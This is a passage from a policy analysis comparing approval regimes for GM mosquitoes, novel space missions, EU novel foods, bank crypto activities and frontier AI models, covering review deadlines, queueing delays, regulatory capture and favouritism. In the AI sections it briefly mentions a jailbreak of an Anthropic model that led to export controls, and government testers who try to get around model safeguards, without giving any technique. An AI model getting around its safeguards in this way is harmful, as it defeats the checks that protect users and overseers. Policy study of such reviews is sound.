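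The FDA reviewed the plan first, and in 2016 it published a preliminary finding that the mosquitoes would do no significant harm to health or the environment. In October 2017 it handed responsibility for such products to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which regulates them as pesticides. Oxitec's *FDA issues final Guidance for Industry, transferring regulatory authority to EPA* (2017) shows that the company then had to prepare a new application.

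Oxitec applied, but it also developed a better strain, in which only the female offspring die. According to EPA's *Emerging Mosquito Control Technologies*, Oxitec submitted a new request in September 2019 and received a permit to field-test this strain in April 2020. Florida's agriculture department also had to approve the tests.

The federal permit came almost 31 months after the change of agency, but the EPA spent less than eight of those months on the request it eventually approved. The rest went to the earlier application and to the company's decision to change strains. Novel products are especially likely to have the problem of a change of agency. A modified mosquito is both an animal and a way to kill pests, so two agencies could plausibly claim authority over it, and the government chose between them only after one had done much of the work.

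Meanwhile, Brazil was already releasing mosquitoes. *Post-release monitoring pathway for the deployment of gene drive-modified mosquitoes* describes a trial that began in Piracicaba in 2016, in which about seven million mosquitoes of the older strain reduced the wild population by as much as 81 percent. Brazil has since approved the newer strain for release nationwide, according to *New self-sexing Aedes aegypti strain eliminates barriers*.

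### The timetable for space certificates

The Office of Space Commerce has tried to prevent delays like Varda's by putting a limit on each stage of its proposed certificate.

1. Each agency has 30 days to review the application. Within the first ten, it can ask for up to two extensions of 30 days each.
2. The Commerce Secretary decides within 120 days of receiving a complete application.
3. If agencies disagree, the Secretary can add 60 days while the dispute moves up from staff to their superiors. If the Secretary and the head of another department still cannot agree, the President decides.
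4. After 180 days, the department must grant the certificate, grant it with conditions or refuse it.

The proposal sends disputes upwards to stop an unresolved disagreement from becoming "a de facto denial". But it sets no separate deadline for the President and does not provide for automatic approval if day 180 passes without a decision. If a company is refused on day 180, takes its full 21 days to ask for reconsideration and gets an answer 60 days later, the whole process will have taken 261 days.

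The office promises "predictability and speed", but Swope warned in August 2026 of added red tape. The certificate's effect depends partly on timing, because the FAA keeps its own 180-day limit. If the FAA accepts the certificate instead of consulting other agencies itself, the company avoids one review. If the two reviews run at the same time, the company has more paperwork but the same wait. If the FAA waits for the certificate before starting its review, the two limits total 360 days. Swope's concern is reasonable, but the outcome depends on agreements between agencies that the pilot has yet to test.

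### Fourteen, thirty or ninety days for AI

The executive order on AI that President Trump declined to sign in May 2026 would have given the government up to 90 days with a new model before other trusted partners received it. Some industry officials wanted 14 days. The order he signed in June allows up to 30, according to BGR (2026), a Washington lobbying firm.

AI companies care about these differences because they release models so often. On 18 November Google released Gemini 4 Neon, its fourth model in seven weeks according to the testing firm Artificial Analysis. At that pace, if every model needed a 30-day review, an average of 2.4 Google models would be under review at any time. With 90-day reviews, the average would eventually reach 7.3, and officials would often be examining models that Google had already replaced internally.

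If every review takes exactly 30 days, a company can still release models at the same rate, each a month later. The delay can be shorter if the developer submits the model for review while finishing its own tests. Delay does more harm if the company needs customer feedback to build the next version, or if it has to start the review again. The FAA has had the second problem with SpaceX's Starship rocket. An official told SpaceNews that the agency's schedule assumes a complete application that does not change, but SpaceX had altered the flight plan and supplied some environmental information late. Restarts could be more common for AI because developers alter their products far more often.

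The June order also sets no deadline for deciding whether a model is covered, and no limit on how long the model may then stay with trusted partners, so the total wait can exceed 30 days. OpenAI's restricted preview of GPT-5.6 lasted twelve days, but the order would have allowed a preview of three months. Developers need to know the total wait to plan a launch, and the argument over 14, 30 or 90 days settled only one part of it.

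### Why queues grow so quickly

A 30-day deadline is realistic only if the authority has enough reviewers. The average number of reviews under way equals the number that arrive each year multiplied by the length of each review in years. If developers submit 40 models a year and each review takes 30 days, an average of about 3.3 reviews (40 × 30/365) are under way at once. If significant updates also need review and submissions rise to 200, the average is about 16. The authority would then need more than sixteen small teams instead of four, all with people who understand frontier models.

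This calculation assumes that a team is always free when a model is submitted. A simple queueing model instead assumes that one team reviews submissions in order, that they arrive at random times, and that some take much longer to review than others. If λ submissions arrive each year and the team can review μ, the average time from submission to decision is 1/(μ − λ) years. With 40 arrivals a year and capacity for 45, that is one fifth of a year, or 73 days. The review takes about eight of those days, and the submission waits in the queue for the other 65.

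| Capacity per year, with 40 submissions | Average time to a decision | Share taking over 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| 45 | 73 days | 66% |
| 50 | 37 days | 44% |
| 60 | 18 days | 19% |
| 80 | 9 days | 4% |

Raising capacity by a third, from 45 to 60, cuts the average wait by three quarters. Without the spare capacity, one difficult case holds up everything behind it, although having reviewers idle for a third of the year, as they are at 60, looks wasteful in a budget. Real waits would probably be longer than these, because developers watch one another and tend to release models in clusters.

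If more models arrive than the team can review, the backlog keeps growing. At CAISI's pace of roughly two assessments a month, it would grow by 16 models a year with 40 annual submissions, and by 176 with 200. An authority in this position would have to approve most updates after a quick check, whatever the law required.

### What happens when the deadline passes

The rules determine whether an activity may go ahead or stays forbidden when an authority misses its deadline. If the FAA misses its 180-day deadline, it must notify two committees of Congress, but the company still has no licence. Under the US rules for large mergers, the deal may go ahead if the deadline passes. The June order on AI is closer to the merger rule, since it gives the government access for a limited time and does not forbid a release afterwards.

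Letting the activity go ahead protects applicants from neglect and gives officials a strong reason to finish on time. But in the queue with capacity for 45, about two thirds of models would reach the market before officials finished reviewing them. Officials who expected this might refuse models on weak grounds, or declare applications incomplete so that the review period never started. A developer could also exploit the rule by submitting several models at once or sending thousands of pages of results in the last week.

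If an activity is forbidden until officials approve it, they can block it by doing nothing. They do not have to give reasons, so the applicant has little to challenge. They also have little incentive to hurry, because the public will blame them for approving a model that does harm but will seldom notice a good one that arrives late.

Varda's capsule shows that a ban is not always the cautious choice. An AI developer could face a similar problem after discovering a way around one of its model's safeguards. If the fix needs approval and the authority does not answer, customers keep using the vulnerable version. Updates that only strengthen a safeguard should therefore go ahead by default, perhaps without any waiting period.

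If the authority misses its deadline for a new model, what happens next should depend, like the burden of proof, on whether the developer can withdraw the model after release. The developer could release a hosted model at the deadline, first to a limited group of customers, unless the authority has given written reasons for one fixed extension. Open weights should stay unpublished until the authority decides. An overdue case could pass automatically to a more senior official with their own deadline, so that the authority couldn't block a release indefinitely by failing to decide. The space proposal does not quite achieve this.

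### What delay costs

Most of the delay in a review system usually falls on products that turn out to be acceptable. Le Bloch and colleagues found that EFSA confirmed the safety of 79 of the 91 foods on which it had published opinions. Only eight of the other twelve failed because of safety concerns. Shortening the wait would therefore mainly benefit people who want safe products. The reviews still serve a purpose, since companies might have offered more dangerous foods if nobody had been checking.

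When a review delays an AI model, users can keep using the previous one, so a 30-day review deprives them only of the improvement, for 30 days. That loss may be small for a minor update and large for a model that can do something entirely new. Customers lost more per day from the nineteen-day shutdown of Fable 5 than they would have from an equally long delay before launch, because they had already built the model into their work.

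Delay can also stop a product from being developed. Varacca and colleagues use a theory of investment under uncertainty to explain why. If a company can wait to invest, and cannot recover its development costs if a product fails, it will invest only when the expected value exceeds those costs by some margin. That margin widens as the outcome becomes less predictable.

Suppose a new food would be worth €10 million if approved, has an 87 percent chance of approval, and costs €6 million to develop and test. Its expected value is €8.7 million. If the company requires an expected value of at least 1.5 times its costs, it needs €9 million and drops the project. If a more predictable procedure lowers the requirement to 1.3 times, it needs €7.8 million and goes ahead. In this case the company would gain from a reliable timetable even if the average wait stayed the same. EFSA's assessments have taken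 from 179 to 1,714 days, so a more predictable procedure could remove a lot of uncertainty.

Applications rose after the 2018 reform even though approval was no faster. Varacca and colleagues attribute this to transitional rules and a new right to protect company data from competitors for five years. Companies seem willing to accept a slow procedure if approval gives them something valuable. AI developers get no comparable protection from a review, and five years of it would be worth little to them.

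People often overstate how much review helps foreign rivals. A fixed 30-day review sets American models back a month relative to foreign ones in total, not with each release, and developers can still use a model internally to build the next one. But if the queue for review keeps growing, the delay gets longer every year and foreign developers can eventually overtake American ones.

### What waiting buys

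A delay is useful if people do something with the time, which for models that are good at hacking mainly means repairing software. Suppose that hospitals, banks and software companies with early access fix half of the remaining flaws every 30 days. They would fix 50 percent of the original flaws in the first month, 25 percent in the second and 12.5 percent in the third. Each extra month adds half as much protection as the one before, while everyone else's loss from waiting stays about the same, which is a good reason to make the head start short rather than long.

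However, the 30 days in the June order come before the trusted partners get the model. During that time the government can test it and share any flaws it finds through its clearinghouse, but the hospitals and banks cannot use it yet. If a foreign developer publishes an equally capable model 100 days after the American one is ready, a 30-day review leaves defenders a head start of at most 70 days, compared with ten under a 90-day review. In this respect, cutting the review from 90 days to 30 improved security as well as pleasing the industry. The government could improve security further by testing the model while the first partners are already using it.

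Extra time for testing also has limited value. In a month, testers can run long tasks, try to get around the safeguards and compare their results with the developer's. They are unlikely to find a fault that appears once in a million uses, and another month would hardly help. A gradual release is more likely to reveal such faults, because more people use the model while the developer monitors it. The authority also learns nothing about a model that sits in a queue for 65 days before anyone opens the file, so hiring enough reviewers would do more for safety than lengthening the deadline.

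## Capture, favouritism and political control

An authority with enough reviewers and a sensible deadline can still decide for the wrong reasons. Companies may win over the officials who review them, or support an expensive approval process because it keeps smaller rivals out. Politicians may use approvals to reward some companies and punish others. A government may give in to a public campaign and overturn its own experts' decision. Regulatory capture, strictly speaking, means that decisions favour the interests of the companies under review, so the term does not cover a politician's grudge or a public campaign.

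All of these are easier to suspect than to prove, because an honest decision can look the same from outside.

| Problem | Evidence that would point to it | Innocent explanation to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Industry influence on the regulator | Officials overrule their own reviewers after private contact with the company | The company had the better argument |
| Incumbents using approval costs against entrants | Large companies lobby for requirements that cost a lot and reduce risk very little | Careful review is expensive |
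| Officials rewarding or punishing companies | Similar products get different treatment, and the difference follows political relations | Officials have secret evidence about one of the products |
| Public pressure overriding the technical review | A government reverses an approval after a campaign, without new evidence | The government made a value judgement that the reviewers were never asked to make |

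### Why capture is hard to prove

In the classic account of capture, published in 1971, the economist George Stigler argued that an industry often acquires regulation for its own benefit, because a few companies with a lot at stake can organise more easily than millions of consumers who each stand to lose little. Suppose a licensing rule costs 100 million consumers $1 a year each and brings five companies $20 million each. No consumer would spend a day fighting the rule to save a dollar, but each company would pay a lobbyist to defend it. Stigler therefore advised scholars to infer a regulation's purpose from who gains, whatever its official aims.

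Carpenter (2004), in *Protection without Capture*, showed how this inference can go wrong. In his mathematical model, all companies have equal political influence and the drug regulator wants to protect its reputation for safety. The regulator updates its estimate of a drug's danger as it watches a series of trials, and approves the drug once the estimate falls below a cutoff. The cutoff is stricter when the regulator is more uncertain, because it would then learn more from further trials.

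Some of a product's danger depends on how careful the company is, which the regulator learns from the company's earlier products. In the model, the variance that measures the regulator's uncertainty about a company is 1 for an unknown company and 1/(1 + M) after M approved products, ignoring applications still under review. Four approvals therefore reduce it to 0.2. As a result, a familiar company tends to get faster approvals than an equally safe newcomer. Up to a point, a familiar company tends to get faster approvals than a newcomer even if its safety record is worse than average.

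Regulators also approve the first drug for a disease faster, because patients with no treatment press hardest for it. Large companies tend to enter new markets first, so they get this advantage more often. Delay also hurts small companies more. A start-up with $12 million in the bank that spends $3 million a month would use up a quarter of its money during a 30-day review and three quarters during a 90-day one.

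Carpenter cites a 1995 government study which found that companies with more submissions to the FDA got shorter reviews, but his theory and Stigler's could both explain that. Carpenter later edited a book on capture with the historian David Moss. According to Wallach's review, they complain that most people who allege capture make no rigorous attempt to prove it.

Fast approvals for the largest AI developers would therefore be weak evidence of favouritism. American government testers have examined models from OpenAI and Anthropic since 2024 but signed an agreement with xAI only in May 2026. If OpenAI's reviews turn out shorter than xAI's, the testers' greater familiarity with OpenAI's models might fully explain the difference. A better test would be to compare companies with similar records, or to look for cases where officials ignored their own testers.

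### A space office that promotes and certifies

The US Office of Space Commerce has a legal duty to help the space industry grow, and under its own proposal it would also decide which missions to certify. It advertises the certificate as a way to "get companies to 'yes'". Congress separated similar roles in 1974, when it broke up the Atomic Energy Commission, partly because the commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety.

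The presumption of approval would produce a high approval rate even if companies had not captured the space office. If the office dismissed a specific objection from the Defense Department without explaining why, that would be stronger evidence of capture. The proposal offers some protection against capture, since other agencies have to put their objections in writing and most of them have no duty to promote the space industry.

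The office also chooses who goes first. Before it published the application form in November 2026, it asked the four companies in its pilot to review the form and suggest changes. This was practical, because they will fill it in first. But if none of the four plans to mine the Moon, for example, the form may suit mining companies badly, and the office might not notice. Asking for public comment afterwards reduces this risk. Officials will also already know the four companies if the FAA and the FCC later start to rely on the certificate, and in Carpenter's model such familiarity is an advantage that companies don't need to lobby for.

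### Exclusive rights and expert ties in food law

The EU's food rules openly favour whoever applies first by protecting company data for five years. The Vietnamese company that won approval for partially defatted cricket powder in January 2023 is the only one allowed to sell that product in the EU until January 2028, unless a rival gets its agreement or applies with separate data. This keeps competitors out, as Stigler would expect, but the law fixes the period in advance and offers it to every applicant. The protection also gives companies a reason to pay for studies that others could otherwise copy.

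The dispute over EFSA has been about its experts' ties to industry. In 2012 the chair of its management board left for a job at an industry-funded science institute, and the EU's auditors criticised how several agencies, including EFSA, handled conflicts of interest. EFSA tightened its rules in 2017 and now generally makes experts who have worked for or advised a company wait two years before joining a panel that covers the company's field. Also in 2017, the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory reported that nearly half of EFSA's panel experts had financial ties to industry.

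The group used a broader definition of a conflict than EFSA, which looks mainly at whether a tie concerns the panel's own subject. EFSA might still allow a toxicologist who has advised a pesticide company to assess novel foods. Its narrower definition leaves it with more experts to choose from, but doesn't account for the toxicologist's hope of future work from a food company with a pesticide business. Under either definition, a financial tie creates an opportunity for bias but doesn't prove that a decision was biased. To prove that, critics would have to find that experts with such ties judged similar evidence more leniently than their colleagues did. EFSA at least publishes the opinions that would make this comparison possible.

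### Burkina Faso reverses an approval

In Burkina Faso, the government stopped an experiment that its own agencies had approved the month before. According to Target Malaria, the biosafety agency approved its male-bias mosquitoes on 11 July 2025 and the environmental agency did so on 15 July. A health research ethics committee also approved them. On 11 August the team released about 16,000 males near the village of Souroukoudingan. The same day, a local coalition called on the government to suspend the permit and publish the documents behind it.

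A week later, judicial police raided the research institute that had carried out the release. They sealed offices as crime scenes and searched staff who "might be carrying mosquitoes in their pockets", according to minutes quoted in *After ‘humiliating’ raid, Burkina Faso halts ‘gene drive’ project to fight malaria* (Kupferschmidt, 2025). On 22 August the research ministry ended the project nationwide. Staff killed the remaining laboratory mosquitoes, and the government sprayed insecticide in the village to kill those already released.

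APA News reported that the ministry announced the closure and described how it would destroy the samples, but according to Semafor, the ministry's statement gave no clear reason. T-Invariant's *No Mosquito in the Ointment* (2025) reports that the government treated the experiment as a threat to sovereignty and that officials wanted "safer alternatives developed locally". The Gates Foundation had funded the project, and Captain Ibrahim Traoré, who took power in a 2022 coup, has built his politics on independence from France and the West.

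The African Centre for Biodiversity (2025), which opposed the project, alleged in a press release that the regulators lacked staff and experience, that the project was not open enough, and that the project's team had used intimidation to obtain consent. Target Malaria maintains that the villages agreed and that it followed national law. An inquiry could have examined these allegations. Publishing the permit documents, as the coalition asked, would have been an easy first step.

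A disinformation campaign also targeted the project. Agence France-Presse found in 2024 that fake social media accounts accusing the project of spreading disease also posted pro-Russian material. T-Invariant concludes that Russia helped to bring the project down, but the evidence is indirect. Its main expert, from a research centre funded by the US Defense Department, considered Russian involvement a reasonable assumption but said that outsiders do not know how Traoré's government makes decisions. A French agency that tracks foreign interference has warned against overestimating the reach of the Russian outlet at the centre of the story.

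The reversal is better documented than its cause. The ministry that ended the project also supervises the biosafety agency that approved it, and the minister had visited the institute in March 2024 to express support. Nobody has published new safety evidence from the weeks between the permit and the raid. So ministers probably overrode the technical review for political reasons, but it is unclear whether they were responding to public pressure or following their own agenda.

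A government can have good reasons to overrule its experts. Toxicologists and ecologists cannot decide whether a country wants foreign-funded insects in its villages. But this government could have settled that question before it issued the permits, and it owed the researchers and the villagers an explanation when it changed its mind.

Target Malaria said it respected the decision and would try to keep a dialogue open with Burkina Faso, where malaria killed an estimated 16,146 people in 2023. The closure also disrupted the plans of scientists in Uganda who were working on their own modified mosquitoes, according to *Mosquito gene drive cancellation disrupts Africa's malaria research* (Nakkazi, 2025).

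### What AI companies have asked for

In 2024 Kevin Wei and colleagues published interviews with 17 experts on AI policy about how companies might capture it. The experts worried mainly that industry influence would lead to weak rules or none. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting (influencing which problems officials work on), and thirteen mentioned advocacy such as lobbying. This was a small survey of opinions, but it suggests a different danger from the one in Stigler's best-known examples, where established companies want regulation to keep competitors out.

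Events in 2026 mostly fit the experts' expectation. The first draft of the executive order failed after a former adviser reportedly passed on the industry's fears, and its replacement shortened the review. OpenAI complained that reviews of its model were not sustainable. Forlini reported in *White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) that Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies went over the review framework with officials in Washington on 4 August.

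The shorter review may be the right choice even though companies like it, since it also lets hospitals and banks start repairs earlier. How officials decided is more worrying than the length of the review, because companies could comment on a text that independent researchers were not allowed to read.

There is little sign that the largest American developers wanted costly reviews to block competitors, but the framework's secrecy may help them anyway, as Stan argued in September. A company that has read the rules can plan its training and launch dates around them, while a newcomer has to guess. Some smaller companies attended the August meeting, so the advantage probably extends to everyone who was invited.

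### The early-access list

The clearest opportunity for favouritism came on 26 June, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick exempted selected organisations from the export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5. He named them in an annex to a letter and reserved the right to change the list "at any time" (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). An unnamed source told Reuters that more than 100 companies and institutions got access, including many in the Fortune 500 (Reuters in the South China Morning Post, *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks*, 2026). GovConWire noted that the department did not disclose how it had chosen them.

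A place on such a list gives a company a commercial advantage. Suppose two security companies compete to protect hospitals, and only one is allowed to use a model that finds flaws other tools miss. That company can win customers without better staff or lower prices. De Mooy calls the arrangement an industrial policy without accountability and expects it to leave out researchers, smaller firms and civil society groups, which have little standing to negotiate for a place.

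The large number of big companies among the recipients does not prove favouritism. Anthropic described the recipients as organisations that "operate and defend critical infrastructure", and in the United States large companies run many of the power grids, banks and telephone networks, so a neutral official would have picked many of the same names. To check for favouritism, an auditor would need the full list and the criteria, and would look for organisations that met the criteria but did not get access.

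The annex had legal force for only four days, because the department lifted the controls on 30 June. Yet De Mooy still described roughly 100 organisations as having access in August. Either De Mooy was referring to the June arrangement or an informal list had stayed in use after the formal one ended. An informal list would be harder to challenge, since a rejected company might have no letter to take to court.

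### Deciding on a company while fighting it

The administration was in a legal fight with Anthropic when it restricted the company's models. After a contract dispute, the Defense Department had been trying since February to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk. In June the Commerce Department issued Anthropic a compulsory order, but two weeks later officials only asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6.

The order's doubtful legal basis also invites suspicion. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the department relied on its power to set interim controls on emerging technologies, and on a rule against exports that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. But a bill to give the department power over remote access was still before Congress. Mayer Brown found no precedent for using these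 grounds to require a licence for every foreigner in the world, though it accepted that public reports gave officials a factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence.

Other facts make retaliation less likely. The warning about the jailbreak came from Amazon, which builds its own models but is also a major investor in Anthropic, so it had little to gain from a ban. The administration said Anthropic had not taken the warning seriously. Fable 5 was already on sale, so officials could not ask for a later launch, as they did with GPT-5.6. They also lifted the controls after eighteen days, while the dispute with the Defense Department was still going on, which would be odd if they had meant to damage the company.

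The most useful evidence would be how officials reacted to equally serious jailbreaks in other companies' models, and when they first discussed restricting Anthropic's. Without that evidence, retaliation is possible but unproven. In his article for the Center for American Progress, Conner accepts that the order may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

Conner mainly argues that no president should have this power alone, whatever the motive was in June. He imagines a government that gives the Republican National Committee early access to a new model before an election and denies it to the Democrats. The government could also delay one company's model while approving one from a competitor in which the president's family has invested. Conner also worries that officials might secretly demand changes to a model's responses about politics before allowing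 its release. He does not claim that any of this has happened, but the rules would not reveal it if it had, because they do not require officials to publish their decisions or reasons.

When the controls ended, Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with US interests, Fortune (2026) reported. He may only have meant that Anthropic had fixed the jailbreak, but the word could also cover changes to the model's political answers. Neither side has described what changed, so outsiders have little way to tell.

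### The case for discretion

The argument for giving officials wide discretion is that they sometimes have to act quickly and on secret information. If a jailbreak lets attackers produce working hacking tools, a six-week hearing would come too late. Officials may also know from a spy that a foreign government is already using the jailbreak, and may be unable to reveal this without endangering the spy.

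These are good reasons to let officials act first and explain later, and to keep some of the evidence secret, but much weaker reasons to conceal that a review took place, how long it lasted or how it ended. De Mooy takes a similar view and wants the thresholds, time limits and outcomes to be public.

Discretion is also more dangerous if the technical advisers depend on the people who make the political decision. The US testing centre belongs to the Commerce Department, but the White House recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026). Close contact could help the White House understand the tests, but informal reporting may leave no record of whether anyone asked the testers to soften or sharpen a finding.

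### Which safeguards would help

Written reasons are the least burdensome safeguard. De Mooy proposes that each review end in one of five results, from permission to proceed to a restriction under a named law, with an explanation tied to published standards. A single explanation proves little, because officials can invent a respectable reason for a decision they made on other grounds. With explanations from several reviews, a rejected company can point to a competitor that was approved despite the same flaw.

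Published criteria would do more against favouritism, because they limit the decision before officials know whom it will affect. Mayer Brown points out that the Commerce Department could list a dangerous AI capability in an existing temporary category for newly controlled technologies. Every developer could then see which capability worried the government, and one that triggered controls on Fable would have triggered them on GPT-5.6 too. The early-access list could also have public criteria, such as running a power grid or a hospital and having a security team able to protect the model.

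An appeal gives little protection if the person who made the decision also hears the appeal. Under the proposed space certificate, a company that loses its certificate would have to ask the Commerce Secretary to reconsider his own decision. De Mooy would send AI appeals to a different authority and require officials to specify how a restricted developer can get its model released.

Courts are more independent but slow. A customer of Anthropic with employees in Canada sued to overturn the June order, arguing in part that the department had exceeded its powers. The controls ended the day Mayer Brown published its account of the suit. The export-control statute also exempts the department's decisions from most of the court review that other agencies face. A developer may also hesitate to sue officials who will soon review its next model, though Anthropic did go to court over the supply-chain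 label. Courts would be more useful if a restriction expired after, say, 30 days unless the government persuaded a judge to extend it, with secret evidence heard in private.

Cooling-off rules, which make people wait before moving between a regulator and a company, address industry influence but do not stop a vindictive minister from interfering. They would also lose more expertise in AI than in food safety. EFSA can wait two years for a toxicologist because the methods used in rat studies change slowly, but an engineer who left an AI company two years ago would know little about its current models. Regulators would lose less expertise by barring reviewers from owning shares in AI companies and from handling their former employer's cases.

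Reports to Congress suit secret subjects because members can read classified evidence in private. Outside requests have achieved little so far. A coalition of more than two dozen members asked for the release of the White House AI framework (Gold, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*, 2026), but a month later Democrats in Congress were still pressing for answers (Gold, *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*, 2026). De Mooy therefore wants failures to report to have consequences, such as automatically notifying an inspector general and eventually letting the whole scheme expire unless Congress renews it.

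Conner suggests that Congress might also be able to override a restriction. Since a 1983 Supreme Court decision, Congress can normally do this only by passing a law, which the president can veto. It would then need a two-thirds vote in both chambers to protect a single company's product. If restrictions instead lapsed unless Congress voted to continue them, the president would need Congress's support to keep one in place.

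Some remedies for industry influence make political favouritism easier. In a September letter published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), a coalition urged the Senate to let the government, not AI companies, set binding safety standards and to require independent audits. This would make it harder for companies to write their own rules, but it would also give officials more demands that they could impose selectively. A law that grants these powers would therefore also need the limits that Conner and De Mooy propose.

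These procedural safeguards would not have helped much in Burkina Faso, where the military leader controls changes to the country's charter. Such safeguards work only if the government accepts that a court or parliament can overrule it.

### Whether general rules are safer

General rules do not always prevent favouritism, because companies can capture them too. A company that persuades legislators to write a loophole benefits with every release until someone closes it, which may take decades, whereas a favourable decision on one model helps only until the developer replaces that model.

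Stigler's reasoning suggests that companies will fight harder over individual decisions than over general rules. If an early launch is worth $300 million to one developer, that developer would pay almost that much to get it. If a looser rule is worth $300 million in total to ten developers, each gains only $30 million and would prefer the others to pay for the campaign. In frontier AI the difference may be small, because half a dozen companies can easily agree to split the cost of lobbying. Individual decisions are also harder for opponents to track. Two dozen advocacy groups can send comments on a bill, but they could not keep up with 40 reviews a year, even if officials announced them.

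A general rule protects companies from officials who want to punish one of them much better than case-by-case approval does. To hurt Anthropic with a general rule, a government would have to restrict OpenAI and Google as well, and they would object. Legislators can sometimes write a threshold that only one company meets, but anyone can read it and ask why. In June, the Commerce Department needed only a letter to act against a single company.

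If an authority publishes its case-by-case decisions, outsiders can compare how it treated different applicants. Someone who suspects that EFSA favours a large food company can compare its opinions on that company's products with those on competitors' products. A single rule may allow no such comparison, and a loophole in it can pass for an honest compromise. Case-by-case approval is therefore clearly more open to favouritism than a general rule when officials decide in secret, but much less so when they have to publish their criteria and reasons.

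## Turning cases into rules, and the alternatives to a case-by-case veto

Published decisions can also help an authority stop deciding every case separately. When reviewers keep giving the same answer for the same reasons, they can turn that answer into a rule and spend their time on applications that are still unusual.

In an invented version of the refuelling case, the Office of Space Commerce approves the first mission on condition that the craft stops 200 metres from the customer's satellite, checks its systems, and backs away automatically if it loses contact with the ground. The office publishes its reasons, so the next company designs its craft to do the same. After several missions, the office puts the condition in every refuelling certificate. Finally, it approves the whole class, so a company that refuels a willing customer's satellite under the standard conditions only has to give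 notice. Officials review only the missions that depart from those conditions.

A clean record supports that last step less strongly than it seems to. If the accident rate were 53 percent per mission, four missions in a row would still avoid an accident one time in twenty. For n missions, the rate that gives the same odds is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is about 10 percent for 30 missions and 1 percent for 300. Few novel space activities will reach 300 missions soon, so the office would need to know why the earlier missions went well, for example from tests in which the craft lost contact and backed away.

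### One list for every food company

The EU made its novel food approvals more general in January 2018. Before then, each approval covered only the company that had applied for it. A second company that wanted to sell the same food had to notify the European Commission and show that its version was "substantially equivalent", often with an opinion from a national food authority. Many chia seed importers did this for much the same seed. Approved foods are now on a single EU list, and any company can sell a listed food that meets the specification and conditions of use, unless the first applicant still has exclusive rights based on its data.

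The reform ended a type of review from which officials could learn little more. The Commission has also loosened conditions as evidence built up, and by 2020 it allowed chia seeds even in ice cream and confectionery.

However, each entry on the list covers only one food, even though it applies across companies. The approval of house crickets does not cover other insect species, and the Commission has not written a general rule admitting every insect that passes certain tests. Many companies can sell the same cricket, but usually only one developer makes a given AI model, so opening each AI approval to other companies would save few reviews. An AI authority would have to generalise from one model to the next, which is much harder.

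### What the space pilot can teach

In its March 2026 proposal, the Office of Space Commerce planned to use the first applications to learn which requirements all novel missions need and which are specific to one type. It might begin with satellite servicing, where companies have spent years agreeing on good practice, then move on to space stations and work on the Moon. With enough experience, it expects to run a more standard process that takes less of other agencies' time.

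The Office of Space Commerce opened the pilot with a Federal Register notice on 20 August and gave companies until 5 October to volunteer, according to K&L Gates' *Office of Space Commerce Opens Pilot for Novel Space Mission Authorizations* (2026). The office promised to be highly selective and to prefer missions important to the industry and likely to happen. Its announcement, *OSC Releases SCC “Call For Interest,” Launches Pilot Phase*, adds that the office would consider whether a clear route to approval could help a company raise private money, which was Moon Express's problem in 2016. The office chose four participants in November.

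Each participant in the pilot completes an application, the agencies identify their concerns, and the Office of Space Commerce works with the participant to resolve them. The office then intends to issue a certificate, which may recommend good practices for the mission. Officials should therefore learn from the pilot how to improve a promising mission, but they will learn much less about when to refuse one, because they picked the promising missions and expect to certify them.

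Lawyers have also questioned whether the office can make rules this way. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, a federal agency normally has to publish a proposed rule, invite comments and consider them before the rule binds anyone. The office argued in March that this process would take months or years, that nobody has yet tried some of the activities, and that a voluntary scheme may not need it. Mondaq's *Office of Space Commerce Releases Updated Mission Authorization Proposal* says the office presents the lack of formal rulemaking as a strength because it lets the office change its procedures quickly.

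*Cleared For Launch* (2026), an analysis by the US law firm Adams and Reese, objects that the process appears to circumvent the Act. The office calls the certificate voluntary because companies can use the existing licences instead, but it also justifies the certificate by arguing that those licences do not properly cover these missions. If they do not, a company that wants legal certainty has no alternative to the certificate. The firm expects that a rejected company could argue in court that the whole process needed public comment, and it worries that other agencies will copy the "voluntary" label to avoid rulemaking.

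The office has a reasonable answer for now. The pilot certificate has no direct legal effect, and since 1947 the Supreme Court has let agencies develop much of their policy through individual decisions. But the answer gets weaker if other agencies start to rely on the certificate. Under the March proposal, the FCC could waive its debris rules for a company on condition that the company obtains a certificate and complies with it, and could then punish a breach. If the office put the same condition in every certificate, it would have written a binding rule without asking the public. It should open a formal rulemaking when a condition becomes standard. By then it will also have cases to show commenters.

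### Crypto approvals that produced few rules

US bank regulators tried requiring prior approval for cryptocurrency activities, but the process produced little that other banks could use. In 2020 and early 2021, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, published letters allowing banks to hold crypto for customers and to take part in some payments with stablecoins, tokens meant to keep a fixed value. In November 2021, it began requiring banks to describe their plans and controls and wait for a written "non-objection" from its supervisors before starting these activities. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) and the Federal Reserve began requiring advance notice from the banks they supervise in 2022.

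The regulators had grounds for caution. The crypto exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, and Silvergate, a bank that served crypto companies, announced four months later that it was closing, after its customers had withdrawn billions of dollars. But a review of novel activities could easily have missed Silvergate's main weakness, its dependence on deposits from one industry, because taking deposits is ordinary banking.

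The notice requirement sometimes worked as an indefinite ban. The FDIC's inspector general found in October 2023 that the agency had asked banks to pause their crypto activities without saying how long its review would take or what would end it. Outsiders saw many of the letters requesting these pauses only after a lawsuit backed by the crypto exchange Coinbase. A bank planning a similar service could not learn from the letters which controls had satisfied the supervisors.

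All three regulators dropped the requirements in March and April 2025, within months of a change of president, which suggests that the reviews ended more because of politics than because of evidence. The OCC reaffirmed that banks could do what its original letters had allowed, under ordinary supervision. In July the regulators published a joint statement on holding crypto for customers, but it explained how existing law applied and did not report what three years of cases had shown. Congress wrote separate rules for stablecoin issuers the same month. Some supervisors probably learned a lot about the banks they examined, but they kept it confidential, so the general rules had to come from elsewhere.

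AI reviews under the June 2026 order could easily go the same way, since the government publishes neither its criteria nor its decisions.

### The FRONTIER Act

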